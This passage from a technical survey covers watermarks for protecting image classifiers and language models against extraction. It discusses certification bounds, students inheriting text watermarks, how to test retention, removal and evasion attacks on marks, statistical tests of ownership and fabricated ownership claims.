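A case with two features and two pictures shows why Karim and colleagues average first. Suppose the bit's score is the average of u₁² − u₂², and the marked model gives both pictures the features (0.8, 0.6), for a score of 0.28. The copy gives them (0.9, 0.436) and (0.7, 0.714), with scores of 0.62 and −0.02. The scores moved by 0.34 and 0.30, more than the margin of 0.28, so a limit that adds up the sizes of the changes picture by picture can't certify the bit. But the changes largely cancel, and the average score is 0.30. The limit on the averaged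 table is about 0.07, which is below the margin and so certifies the bit.

In the main study, this method certified 50 to 60 of the 64 bits in every feature-trained copy. Since 46 correct bits are enough to pass the ownership test, it guaranteed detection in all ten. The corresponding limits for the scores certified no bits in the copies trained on probabilities, yet the owner detected the mark in all ten of those copies. These limits are too loose because they ignore how errors in different classes cancel.

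A certificate applies to one copy that the owner has already measured. It explains why the mark is readable there but doesn't promise that the mark will survive the next attack. Karim and colleagues state several other limits:

- They leave out services that return only hard labels or only the few highest probabilities.
- A copier who rotates the features, which preserves all distances between pictures, makes the feature mark unreadable with the key alone.
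- The pictures used to read the feature mark are not secret, so a copier can give altered features for just those pictures.
- Four of five standard removal methods erased the score mark from every copy trained on probabilities, though the copies lost 11 to 19 percentage points of accuracy. The feature mark survived all five, but none of them retrained the layer through which the owner reads it.

### Text watermarks in language models

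Text watermarks apply the same idea to language models on a large scale. They use a secret key to favour certain tokens (words or parts of words), often chosen according to the tokens just before. Readers don't notice the bias, but the owner can detect it statistically. If a copier trains a student model on the text, the student may acquire the same bias.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that a model trained on watermarked text can learn to produce the watermark itself. They trained Llama 2 7B on 640,000 watermarked passages, then tested the text it generated for the watermark. When the watermark's favoured tokens depended on one preceding token, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁶. When they depended on two, it was 0.1, which is only weak evidence, though still below the 0.5 expected of text without a watermark. Further training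 on normal text removed the learned watermarks.

Later work deals with students trained on a model's written-out reasoning. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarks passed from a model with 14 billion parameters to one with 3 billion. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) credits Sander and colleagues with an earlier test for such inheritance, which checks the student's text for favoured tokens. Chang and colleagues' own test measures how the text would change the weights of a separate probe model, then checks whether that change fits the owner's key better than decoy keys. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the earlier test. Further training on clean text can still weaken detection. The question is now practical because, as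 Chang and colleagues note, Claude models released from August 2026 onwards watermark their text.

A student model may pick up a mark without training on the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), students picked up a mark from only the numerical scores that a model gave their answers. The mark survived continued training, although targeted removal weakened it.

The student models in *TextSeal* and in the experiments by Gu and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues started from pretrained weights, so these results don't show what a network trained from random weights would inherit. But the starting weights did not contain the watermark. Even in Gu and colleagues' main experiment, where teacher and student were the same base model, the watermark came from the procedure that picked the teacher's tokens, so it could reach the student only through the training text.

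## Testing a mark by extracting and cleaning your own model

An owner can test before release whether a mark survives extraction, and a reviewer can ask to see the results. But the results depend heavily on how the tester simulates the attack. Published retention rates for one scheme on CIFAR-10 range from 0.6% to 99.7%.

### One scheme, four teams

That scheme is Entangled Watermark Embeddings (EWE), which trains a model to represent triggers much like pictures of the target class. Jia and colleagues invented it and measured it first. Lee, Song and colleagues measured it again for *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, and Xiao and colleagues and Mei and colleagues used it as a baseline for schemes of their own. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

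| Team | Copier's queries | Triggers: marked model | Triggers: copy | Triggers: unmarked model | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Owner's training pictures | 25.7% | 18.7% | Already subtracted | 81.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | Half of the test pictures, plus CIFAR-100 | 15.5% | 52.0% | – | – |
| Xiao and colleagues | Some task pictures, plus ImageNet | 99.9% | 99.3–99.7% | 17.5% | 83.8–89.2% |
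| Mei and colleagues, soft labels | Owner's training pictures | 100% | 15.0% | 0% | 87.1% |
| Mei and colleagues, hard labels | Owner's training pictures | 100% | 0.6% | 0% | 83.5% |
| Mei and colleagues, soft labels | Synthetic pictures | 100% | 87.4% | 0% | 88.1% |

Jia and colleagues subtract the unmarked model's rate and the other teams don't, but this matters little. Subtracting 17.5 from 99.7 still leaves 82.

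How well the owner embedded the mark matters more. The first two teams' marked models missed most of their triggers, so little of the mark could pass to the copies. The marked models of Xiao, Mei and their colleagues had learned nearly every trigger, yet retention in the copies differs by almost 85 percentage points.

The difference in query pictures most likely explains that gap, though neither paper confirms this. Xiao and colleagues give their copier 2,500 pictures (5% of the training data) and a budget of 25,000 queries, so most of the queries must have been ImageNet pictures. Mei and colleagues' copier used the owner's 50,000 training pictures. When they switched to synthetic pictures, retention of the same scheme rose from 15.0% to 87.4%. Other marks have also survived copying better when the queries were pictures from outside the task.

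The triggers probably differed as well. Unmarked models gave the chosen answer on 17.5% of Xiao and colleagues' triggers but on none of Mei and colleagues', which would be odd if both teams had used similar pictures and classes. The code also differed. Lee and colleagues ran the inventors' original program, while Mei and colleagues took theirs from *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a systematic study of the robustness of image-classifier watermarks. Xiao and colleagues cite that study as early evidence that extraction can remove a mark.

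In the strangest result, Lee and colleagues' copy gave the chosen answer more than three times as often as the model it came from, so inheritance can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps something in the extraction pushed the trigger pictures towards the target class. Extracting a copy of an unmarked model in the same way would have shown whether it did.

Retention varies almost as much for margin-based marks, which protect a whole neighbourhood around each trigger. Their inventors, Kim and colleagues, found 82% retention with soft labels on CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues found 46% when the copier had separate data. Xiao and colleagues found 10%, the same rate as in their unmarked models. They used only ten triggers where Kim and colleagues had used 100, so 10% is a single match. Their marked model was 73.8% accurate, compared with 87.8% in the original work. Xiao and colleagues blame this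 on the scheme's incompatibility with data augmentation, the usual practice of training on shifted and flipped versions of each picture. Testing such an inaccurate model may reveal little about how well the scheme can work.

For MEA-Defender, whose triggers combine two classes, Lv and colleagues reported between 84% and 98% on CIFAR-10. Mei and colleagues ran the published code and got lower values than most of those reported. They also point out that the original paper gives 84.40% in one table and 71.05% in another for identical conditions. Xiao and colleagues measured 99%. Their ImageNet queries may again explain the higher figure, since Lv and colleagues also got their best result with a copier who used a general photograph collection.

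These differences are too large for a reviewer to rank two schemes by comparing numbers from separate papers. The comparison is meaningful only if one team first confirmed that both marks worked in the marked models, then tested both schemes against the same copier.

### Fixing the copier

Before extracting anything, the owner should write down what the simulated copier has and does. Each choice below can change the result by itself.

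| Setting | What to try | What a narrower test can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Query data | Pictures from the task, and outside or synthetic ones | The mark may reach copies only through outside pictures, as EWE's mostly did for Mei and colleagues |
| Labels | Soft and hard | The mark may depend on the probabilities. EWE fell from 15.0% to 0.6% without them |
| Architecture | The owner's, and a very different one | The mark may suit one kind of network. T2S copies kept 99.9% in the owner's architecture and 80.5% in a transformer |
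| Query budget | Several sizes, up to what a serious thief could afford | A small budget gives poor copies, which say little about good ones |
| Starting weights | Random ones, and public pretrained ones | A copy that starts close to the marked model may keep a mark that a fresh network would lose |

The hardest case for most marks is a copier with plenty of task pictures, hard labels and random starting weights. If there is time for only one test, it should cover this case. An owner whose service returns only hard labels can skip tests with soft labels, but an owner whose service returns probabilities still needs to test hard labels, because a copier can keep only the top class.

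The simulated thief should also try several learning rates and training lengths, as a real one would, and choose the settings that give the most accurate copy. Lee and colleagues found that at least five of the eleven schemes they examined failed against kinds of attack that the schemes' designers had already tried, probably with weak settings.

Retention means little without the copy's accuracy. Lee and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the resulting model loses no more than five percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, their copies kept just 0.8% of a stamped-text mark but lost more accuracy than that, so the table of outcomes lists the attack as failed. A reader who saw only that table might think the mark had survived, but the attack failed because the copies were too inaccurate. A thief with more task pictures might have made an accurate copy that was equally free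 of the mark. A poor copy can also seem to retain a mark it lacks, because it puts nearly everything into the owner's target class.

Testing on one dataset isn't enough either. In the same experiments, when the mark was made from unrelated pictures, copies kept 100% of it on the traffic-sign dataset, 95% on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100.

### How many copies, and of what

Two copies of one marked model can differ a lot. Mei and colleagues' 15.0% for EWE is an average over five trials with a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so a single trial could easily have given 6% or 24%. The meaning of ± can also vary between papers. Mei and colleagues use it for the standard deviation, while Xiao and colleagues use it for the largest deviation they saw in five runs.

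The bad cases also matter more to an owner than the average. Suppose five copies keep 90%, 85%, 80%, 10% and 5% of the mark. The owner couldn't prove that the last two were stolen, even though the average, 54%, sounds adequate. The owner should report each copy separately, or the share of copies that would pass the ownership test.

All of these copies should come from the exact model that the owner plans to release. They should also be new copies that the owner hasn't used to choose settings or rehearse the theft.

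The number of triggers limits how precisely a test can measure retention. If the true retention is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten triggers and 5 with 100.

The owner needs to test independent models as well as copies. Mei and colleagues' 15.0% is clearly above the 0% of their unmarked models, but it would be no evidence of copying against the 17.5% base rate that Xiao and colleagues measured for the same scheme. The independent models should vary at least as much as the copies and include different architectures, some adversarially trained models, and a few models about as inaccurate as the worst copies.

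The test is more informative if the owner also extracts some copies from an unmarked version of the model, with the same queries and settings. Any trigger that works in those copies works because of the extraction, not the mark. Yang, Dang and Chang included this control when they distilled marked networks, and the HoneypotNet experiments included it too, but most other tests don't.

### A copier who knows the scheme

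Lee and colleagues criticize designers of trigger-set watermarks for testing them against only a few of the known attacks and for assuming that the attacker didn't know which scheme the owner had used.

To see how much this mattered, Lee and colleagues embedded eleven schemes in models for five datasets (MNIST, traffic signs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet), which made 55 marked models. They collected six known attacks:

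- Fine-tuning, extraction and pruning aim to remove the mark. Pruning deletes some of the network's weights.
- In evasion, the thief's service recognises trigger queries and gives random answers to them.
- In the other two attacks, the thief claims the model as their own, either by adding a second mark or by making inputs that happen to get suitable answers.

Ten of the eleven original papers had tested at most three of these six attacks. Only Jia and colleagues had tested extraction.

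Lee and colleagues' copier had half of the test pictures and a collection of outside pictures, labelled all of them with the marked model, and trained a copy from scratch. If a mark counts as lost when fewer than 10% of its triggers work, 16 of the 55 models yielded a usable copy that had lost the mark. With a threshold of 80%, the number rises to 26. That threshold is strict, since 60% retention can be excellent evidence when the base rate is 1%, so a reviewer should ask for the retention rates instead of a count of failures.

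In the next test, the copier knew the scheme but not the triggers. Such a copier can make triggers like the owner's and train the copy not to respond to them. On CIFAR-10, the mark made from unrelated pictures fell from 95% in the ordinary test to 9%, and EWE fell from 52% to 38%. With the 80% threshold, each of the eleven schemes now failed on at least one dataset.

This copier also had the marked model's weights, which Lee and colleagues assume the thief has stolen. A copier limited to queries couldn't imitate the triggers in quite the same way, but they would have the weights of their own copy and, if the mark works in that copy, could study it there. So the result still matters for extraction, though the drop might be smaller.

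Knowing the scheme doesn't always help a copier remove the mark. On CIFAR-100, retention of a noise mark rose from 46% to 88% when the copier used this knowledge. In fine-tuning tests, Lee and colleagues found that the imitations were good for some triggers, such as noise, but poor for others, such as stamped text. An owner should therefore test the mark both with and without this knowledge and report the version that removes more of it.

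A copier who knows the scheme may also use simpler attacks, such as discarding the queries whose answers look wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' test, this removed most of the blended mark. The simulated copier should also have a few true labels, since these weaken marks too.

Evasion needs a separate test because a thief's service may not return the model's real output for every query, as a practice copy does. Lee and colleagues trained a detector on ordinary pictures to flag any that looked different. It told triggers from ordinary pictures at least 85% of the time for 38 of the 55 models. On CIFAR-10 it caught nearly all the noise triggers but did no better than chance on the unrelated pictures and EWE's triggers.

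### Pruning a copy, and copying it again

A thief who has copied a model has the copy's weights and can keep modifying them. The owner should modify the practice copies too, since a mark that carries over to a copy may not survive later changes.

Pruning seems to be a weak threat to the newer marks. Mei and colleagues pruned copies of their T2S models, which the owner had tuned by simulating the theft. Retention stayed above 90% until they had removed more than 70% of the weights, while the copies' accuracy began to fall sharply at 50%. Storing each weight in only four bits left retention above 95% and also damaged accuracy. Jia and colleagues pruned copies with EWE marks on two datasets and had to lose more than 40 percentage points of accuracy to push retention below 20%. One would expect this if the mark and the task share features, because a thief then can't delete the mark without deleting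 features the task needs.

In a second extraction, the thief queries the first copy and trains another network on its outputs. If each extraction preserved the same share of a mark, 60% retention in the first copy would become 36% in the second, and 15% would become about 2%.

The T2S mark hardly weakened when Mei and colleagues extracted the copies again with soft labels, using either pictures like the owner's or pictures from another dataset. On CIFAR-10, the second copies kept 99.9% and 100% of the mark. On CIFAR-100, they kept 96.7% and 100%, and the largest drop from first to second copy was 0.67 percentage points. The first copy had evidently learned the ordinary answers that carry the mark, so the second could learn them from it.

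The opposite is likely with DAWN, because its triggers come from the thief's own queries. If the thief queries the first copy with new task pictures, the triggers won't be among them and the second copy should lose the mark. If the thief reuses the original queries, the first copy repeats the wrong answers and the second can memorise them again. An owner who relies on DAWN should therefore test a second extraction with new pictures. Szyller and colleagues concentrate their own robustness tests on what a thief can do while training, and cite earlier work as evidence that marks of this general type survive pruning and fine-tuning, but neither kind of test covers a second extraction.

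### Removing the mark from a copy

Xiao and colleagues looked for a stronger way to clean a copy. They noted that most owners make a trigger by altering an ordinary picture and giving it a different label, so the model must have a decision boundary between the picture and its altered version. That boundary remains even if the mark shares features with the task, and a thief who disturbs such boundaries can break the mark without knowing the triggers. In the tests, the thief had the copy's weights and 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data.

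| Scheme | Unmarked models | Copy before removal | Copy after removal | Copy's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 17.5% | 99.7% | 5.9% | 89.2%, 88.5% |
| MEA-Defender | 1.0% | 99.2% | 4.8% | 82.2%, 81.4% |
| Blended pictures | 1.5% | 39.4% | 2.8% | 90.0%, 88.8% |
| Margin-based | 10.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 71.3%, 71.1% |

In these experiments, the EWE and MEA-Defender marks survived extraction almost perfectly, but the thief then removed nearly all of both marks while reducing the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point. A tester who stopped after extraction would have rated both marks as excellent.

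Xiao and colleagues summarise the effect as a reduction of at least 88.79%. This figure is for marked models, not copies, and fits the CIFAR-10 results if read as percentage points. The smallest drop there was MEA-Defender's, from 96.5% to 7.6%. On Imagenette, MEA-Defender's mark fell by only 76 points because it started at 79.5%, and for blends in copies the drop was 37 points because little of the mark had transferred to the copies.

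They also write that removal took every mark below the level of unmarked models. Their tables support this for EWE and the margin-based mark, but not for the other two. Copies with the MEA-Defender mark still gave the chosen answer on 4.8% of triggers, against 1.0% for unmarked models. The 5,000 triggers made up 10% of the training data. An owner who tested all of them would see about 238 matches, compared with about 48 from an unmarked model. The mark is far weaker, but whether it is useless depends on whether other differences between models could produce such a gap.

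Xiao and colleagues compared their method with eight older ones, none of which removed every mark. Neural Cleanse, which searches a model for hidden trigger patterns, cut the blended mark in copies to 1.5% but left EWE at 96.7%. Jia and colleagues had also found that EWE resists Neural Cleanse and two kinds of pruning, and concluded that such defences don't work against it. But another older method, which shifts the network's features during fine-tuning, cut EWE to 5.3% in copies and MEA-Defender to 5.2%, about as low as the new attack did. This is the first of Lee and colleagues' two mistakes again, because EWE had withstood the methods its designers tried but not this one. An owner should use several removal methods that work in different ways, and report the lowest retention among copies that are still accurate.

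### Class-feature watermarks

Xiao and colleagues proposed the class-feature watermark in response to their own attack. The owner collects several kinds of pictures from outside the task and gives them all the same label. For CIFAR-10, these were 150 pictures from ten CIFAR-100 classes that CIFAR-10 doesn't contain. The model has to learn to group these pictures together, although they have no visible feature in common. Because no trigger is an altered version of a task picture, the thief has no boundary between an original and its altered version to disturb.

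Using varied pictures keeps the base rate down, because an unmarked model should spread them over many classes. Xiao and colleagues found that outside pictures can cause false alarms if they are too unlike the task's pictures. As a safeguard, they measure the similarity between the two sets on a scale from 0 to 1, and the owner makes a claim only if it is above 0.98.

The owner first trains the model on the task and the triggers together, then fine-tunes it with two added losses:

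L = L_basic − λ₁ · L_RepS + λ₂ · L_CD²

L_basic preserves the model's ordinary answers and keeps its trigger answers correct. The other two terms are meant to help the mark survive extraction and attempts to remove it.

L_RepS (for "representation similarity") uses the same cosines as Xiao and colleagues' entanglement score, but adds them up over the later layers instead of taking the smallest. Because of the minus sign, training raises this sum, so the triggers come to use the same features as the task.

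L_CD² (for "change of distance under distortion") keeps the triggers close to one another after a thief has distorted the features:

L_CD² = average over pairs of triggers of |(f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)) · V|

Here f(x) is the list of features the network computes for picture x just before its output layer, and V contains the main directions in which the features of ordinary pictures vary. Xiao and colleagues argue that extraction and fine-tuning distort a network mostly along these directions. In most of their measurements, the directions before and after the distortion matched well.

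As an example of how the loss works, suppose there are two features, ordinary pictures vary mainly in the first, and extraction triples that feature. Two triggers at (0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5) start 0.6 apart and end up 1.8 apart. Two triggers at (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.8) also start 0.6 apart, but they stay that way because they differ only in the second feature. The loss is 0.6 for the first pair and zero for the second, so training moves the triggers to positions where extraction won't push them apart.

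Xiao and colleagues tested the two losses separately on CIFAR-10:

| Added losses | Entanglement score | Marked model's accuracy | Copy's retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 93.7% | 57.3% |
| L_RepS only | 0.92 | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| L_CD² only | 0.04 | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| Both | 0.75 | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| EWE's entanglement loss instead | 0.85 | 90.1% | 73.3% |

L_RepS accounts for nearly all of the gain in retention, and it reduces accuracy less than EWE's loss does. But the third row doesn't fit the theory behind L_RepS well. Xiao and colleagues had found that retention of other marks collapses when the entanglement score is below 0.3, yet here a mark with a score of 0.04 kept more than two thirds of its triggers. They attribute this to the use of real photographs as triggers. An owner shouldn't treat a low score as proof that a mark will be lost, or skip the extraction test because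 the score is high.

### Testing for a cluster

L_CD² matters mainly for how the owner reads the mark. In one experiment, removal cut the share of triggers in the chosen class from 100% to 19.6%, but the triggers' features still formed a tight cluster. Most of the triggers had moved together into another class. An owner who can see only labels can look for this by counting the triggers that land in either the chosen class or the class to which the group tends to move. Xiao and colleagues use the ordinary data to predict this second class, which is the one whose features vary in the direction most opposed to that of the chosen class.

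They tested this on five tasks, using two extraction attacks that select their queries from a pool of candidates. They then applied their removal method to the copies. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its pictures sorted into 20 broad classes, and DBPedia is a collection of short encyclopedia texts.

| Task | Unmarked models, either class | Copies before removal, either class | Copies after removal, either class | Copies after removal, chosen class only |
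|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.0% | 88.0–94.0% | 74.7–79.3% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-20 | 6.7% | 81.3–85.3% | 64.7–70.7% | 56.0% |
| Imagenette | 11.4% | 83.3–86.7% | 73.3–76.7% | 61.3% |
| DBPedia | 15.4% | 94.3–97.3% | 80.6–88.7% | 73.5% |
| Speech Commands | 8.7% | 94.0–95.0% | 79.4–82.1% | 70.1% |

Xiao and colleagues state that copies keep at least 70.15% of the mark after extraction and removal. The result on CIFAR-20 is lower, at 64.7%, and the others reach 70.15% only if triggers put into either of two classes are counted. Other papers count only the chosen class, and by that measure the figures run from 56% to 73%. Retention is still far better than with older marks. After the same treatment, copies with EWE, MEA-Defender or blended marks put between 16% and 22% of their triggers into either class. The mark reduces the accuracy of the owner's model only slightly on most tasks, by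 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 for example, but by 2.7 points on Imagenette.

Counting two classes can let the owner cheat, or fool themselves. The test is fair if the owner names the second class before querying the suspect model. If the owner looks at the answers first and then adds the most common other class, an innocent model will score higher too, because scattered answers are never spread perfectly evenly. The owner also needs to score the unmarked models on the same two classes.

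The class-feature mark also held up against nine other removal methods. On CIFAR-10, copies kept at least 72.7% in either class, and two standard anomaly detectors had trouble picking out its triggers among ordinary queries. But all of these attacks predate the scheme or target a different kind of mark. The strongest one disturbs boundaries that class-feature watermarks were designed not to have. A thief who knew that the owner had used outside pictures could attack the cluster instead, and an owner considering the scheme should test that attack before trusting the 70% figure.

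## Proving that a suspect model is a copy

A copy that has lost most of a mark may still be recognisable, because the owner only has to show more matches than an independent model would plausibly produce. For example, the small CIFAR-10 network that Szyller and colleagues trained with dropout learned only about 62 of DAWN's 250 triggers (25%). An independent model with a 10% chance of matching each trigger would average 25 matches, and its chance of matching at least 62 would be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹.

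### The binomial test

The owner starts from the hypothesis that the suspect is independent. Suppose an independent model matches each trigger with probability b, the base rate, and one match doesn't make another more likely. The probability of at least k matches on n triggers is then the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) · bⁱ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

A small p-value makes it hard to believe that the suspect model was trained independently, but it is not the probability that it was. An owner who screens 10,000 independent models with a test that wrongly flags one in 10,000 should expect one false match.

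Szyller and colleagues set the pass mark in advance as a tolerated error rate e, the largest share of triggers that a suspect may miss and still count as a copy. For T triggers and m classes they assume a base rate of 1/m and add up the probabilities of every acceptable number of errors:

P(pass) = Σ C(T, i) · ((m − 1)/m)ⁱ · (1/m)ᵀ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to e·T, rounded down

In their example, a model has 256 classes, the owner uses 70 triggers, and e is 80%. The suspect may miss up to 56 triggers, so 14 matches are enough. An independent model would average about 0.3 matches, and its chance of reaching 14 is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. That is below their target of 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰.

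With such a generous tolerance, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of classes. Szyller and colleagues suggest the same 80% tolerance for copies like the one trained with dropout. With ten classes and 250 triggers, an independent model would pass with a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. Passing is therefore good evidence against a single suspect, but this probability is still far higher than 2⁻⁶⁴.

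### Fifteen matches out of fifty

Suppose an owner has 50 triggers for a ten-class model, and a suspect matches 15 of them. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Average matches of an independent model | Chance of 15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.0074%, or 1 in 13,500 |
| 17.5% | 8.75 | 2.1%, or 1 in 47 |
| 20% | 10 | 6.1%, or 1 in 16 |

The 10% is the chance rate for ten classes. Jia and colleagues use it as a cautious upper limit for EWE, and often saw lower rates. But Xiao and colleagues measured an average of 17.5% for EWE, with deviations of up to 2.45 percentage points, so one of their unmarked models may have come close to 20%.

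If the true rate is 17.5%, an owner who assumes 10% overstates the evidence by a factor of about 285. At 17.5%, the owner would need 21 matches for evidence at least as strong as 15 matches would give at 10%. Estimating the base rate from the number of classes is therefore a poor substitute for measuring it, particularly if the owner chose triggers to resemble the target class.

### Triggers that share a label

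The binomial formula also assumes that the matches are independent of one another, which is doubtful when all triggers share a label. T2S labels its altered trucks "frog", so every match depends on how a model responds to the added pattern and on its decision boundary between trucks and frogs. Some independently trained models may therefore match many triggers and others hardly any.

If half of all independent models matched 5% of such triggers and the other half matched 30%, the average would still be 17.5%, but about 28% of independent models would reach 15 matches out of 50, compared with 2.1% in the table.

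Adding triggers doesn't help much. With 2,000 of them, the owner would know very precisely that a suspect matches 30%, but not how common that rate is among independent models. Yang and colleagues analysed false claims against DeepTracer's marked models for ten classes, 2,000 test samples and a threshold of 20%, and found that such claims had a negligible chance of succeeding. Their calculation treats each sample as a separate trial with a one-in-ten chance of a match. But a model that matched 30% of samples because of a single shared tendency would exceed the 20% threshold almost every time.

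Random labels avoid most of this problem. If the owner draws each trigger's label separately and at random from the ten classes, a model built without knowledge of the labels has exactly a 10% chance of matching each one, whatever it predicts. Even a model that classifies every trigger as a frog matches only the triggers that were given that label. The randomness comes from the owner's draw, so the binomial formula holds however similar the pictures are. Karim and colleagues prove the corresponding result for TwinMark's random message, where each bit has an even chance of matching. However, several marks that survive extraction well, including T2S and MEA-Defender, rely on a shared label.

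Even with random labels, the guarantee is an average over all the draws the owner could have made, but the owner uses only one. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for watermarks in AI-generated text and images in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*. If 90% of secret keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average false-alarm rate is 1%. But a provider that drew one of the bad keys has a rate of 10% on all the human writing it checks. Their experiments on several deployed and published schemes found keys with false-alarm rates well above the advertised level. In the same way, a model owner could draw labels that many independent models tend to give, and so mistake those models for copies.

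The remedy is to test many independent models on the actual trigger set and measure the share that pass. The number of models tested limits what the owner can claim. If none of 20 models passes, the true share could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

*MeMark* (2026) presents a watermark for spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. In its main experiment, the best wrong key matched 50 of 64 bits, so the threshold was set at 51. None of 30,000 new random keys then passed, which puts the pass rate for random keys below 0.01% with 95% confidence. Fixing the threshold before the final test was good practice. But the experiment used only 21 models, so it measures how often a random key fits those models and doesn't show how often other models would fit one particular key.

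### Retention and the number of queries

Jia and colleagues used a t-test (a standard comparison of averages) against the chance rate to calculate how many triggers an owner has to send for 95% confidence. If a copy retains more than 23% of the mark, 30 triggers are enough, which is also the fewest for which they consider the test valid. At 18.7%, the lowest average they found for EWE, the owner needs just under 100. The number rises steeply as retention approaches the chance rate.

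The curve requires the full rate, but the 18.7% is what remains after subtracting an unmarked model's rate. The full rate was at least as high, so the estimate of 100 queries is cautious in this respect. The spread of 12.3 percentage points between runs is a more serious problem. A copy at the low end would be only about six points above an unmarked model's rate and would take far more queries to identify.

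A confidence level of 95% is also too low for an accusation, since the test would flag one independent model in 20. An owner might instead require a p-value below one in a million. If the copy keeps 50% of the mark and matches exactly that share of the triggers, the owner needs about 24 triggers at a base rate of 10%, and 44 at 17.5%. If it keeps only 20%, the owner needs about 260 triggers at the lower base rate and more than 5,000 at the higher one. When the mark is weak, a small improvement in retention or a lower base rate can therefore greatly reduce the number of queries needed.

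These numbers apply to one mark and one suspect. If an owner tests 1,000 separate marks on an independent model, and each has a 1 in 13,500 chance of a false match, the chance that at least one matches is about 7%. DAWN creates a mark for every customer, so Szyller and colleagues divide the allowed chance of a false match by the number of customers. For a service with a million customers, they divide 2⁻⁶⁴ by a million, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶ for each mark. At the 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ calculated above for ten classes, a million marks would produce an average of 1.7 false matches on each independent model.

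Karim and colleagues make a similar correction by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests. The owner has to fix this number beforehand. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026), which covers marks for models that control robots, extends the correction to many owners, any of whom might hold a key that matches a model by chance. It also considers a cheat who keeps trying random keys. If each key has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, the cheat needs about a million guesses on average.

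### When the suspect returns only labels or refuses to answer

An ordinary trigger test counts only top classes, so it works on a service that returns hard labels, though these give the owner less information than soft labels. If a copy gives the chosen class a probability of 30% where independent models give it 2%, soft labels show the difference, but hard labels hide it whenever another class has a higher probability. CosWM and TwinMark's score mark need the probabilities or scores.

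Some services refuse inputs that look unusual. Suppose the suspect answers 30 of the 50 triggers and matches 15, with a base rate of 10%. Counting only the answered triggers gives a p-value of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, while counting the refusals as misses gives the 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the earlier example. The second method is safer because an honest service may also refuse odd inputs, and the pictures it accepts may be the ones most likely to match. The owner should choose the rule before sending any queries, and should not treat a refusal as evidence of copying.

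A thief can also give random answers to suspected triggers, which reduces the matches towards chance. With DAWN, the triggers come from the thief's own queries, so the thief can store those pictures and look up each incoming one. Szyller and colleagues found that adding slight noise to the triggers loses few matches, so the owner can use it to defeat an exact lookup. The thief then has to compare each incoming picture with the whole collection, which took more than 7 seconds per query for 100,000 pictures. Szyller and colleagues consider this impractical, but an approximate search could be much faster, so the delay may not protect the owner.

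### DAWN's registration and verification

A low p-value persuades others only if they can trust how the owner obtained it. Szyller and colleagues describe a procedure that uses a trusted judge and a public, timestamped record, such as a blockchain. The owner first publishes a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code that identifies the file without revealing its contents. As customers send queries, the owner also publishes a hash of each customer's mark, linked to the model's hash, and can publish updated hashes as the mark grows.

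In a dispute, the owner gives the judge the model and the relevant customer's mark in confidence. The judge then takes five steps:

1. Compute the hash of the mark and find its entry in the public record.
2. Compute the hash of the owner's model and check that the mark's entry refers to it.
3. Check that the owner registered the model before the mark.
4. Send the triggers to the suspect and check that its error rate is below e.
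5. Send the same triggers to the owner's model and check that its real answers differ from the wrong ones in the mark.

The last step rules out marks made from the model's ordinary answers, which other good models might also give. The judge also adjusts the p-value for the number of marks the owner has registered for the model.

The suspect's developer can contest the result by giving the judge a model that agrees with the public service on all the triggers. If the developer registered that model before the owner registered theirs, the judge treats it as an original. An innocent developer who never registered a model can't use this defence.

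A successful test shows that the marked answers probably reached the suspect model's training data, but not who put them there. The customer may have passed the answers on or published them in a dataset, and the suspect model's developer may not know where they came from.

### False claims

The simplest way for a dishonest accuser to fake evidence is to choose the triggers after querying the suspect model. The accuser could assign random labels to 1,000 unusual pictures, send the pictures to a ten-class service, and find about 100 for which the service returns the assigned label. If the accuser presents 50 of those as a secret trigger set, the suspect matches all 50, and the binomial formula gives a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of matching them all by chance, although nobody has copied anything.

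*MeMark* tests a similar trick, in which the accuser can inspect the model's internals. On an unmarked model, a random key matched 13 of 32 bits, well below the threshold of 22, but a key that the accuser chose to fit what the model already did matched all 32.

Requiring the accuser to register the triggers before the suspect exists would stop this, but the attack in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gets round such a rule by using adversarial examples that transfer between models. The accuser trains a source model and several others on data like the future suspect's, alters 100 pictures until these models tend to make the same mistakes on them, and registers the pictures with the mistaken answers. Models that other people later train on similar data will probably make many of the same mistakes.

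Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using an accuser and a suspect with separate data and different architectures. They considered several thresholds that a judge might set from honestly made triggers. The stricter threshold below is the lowest match rate among known copies. The more practical one averages the match rates of copies and independent models.

| Scheme | Average threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent suspect's matches |
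|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| EWE | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
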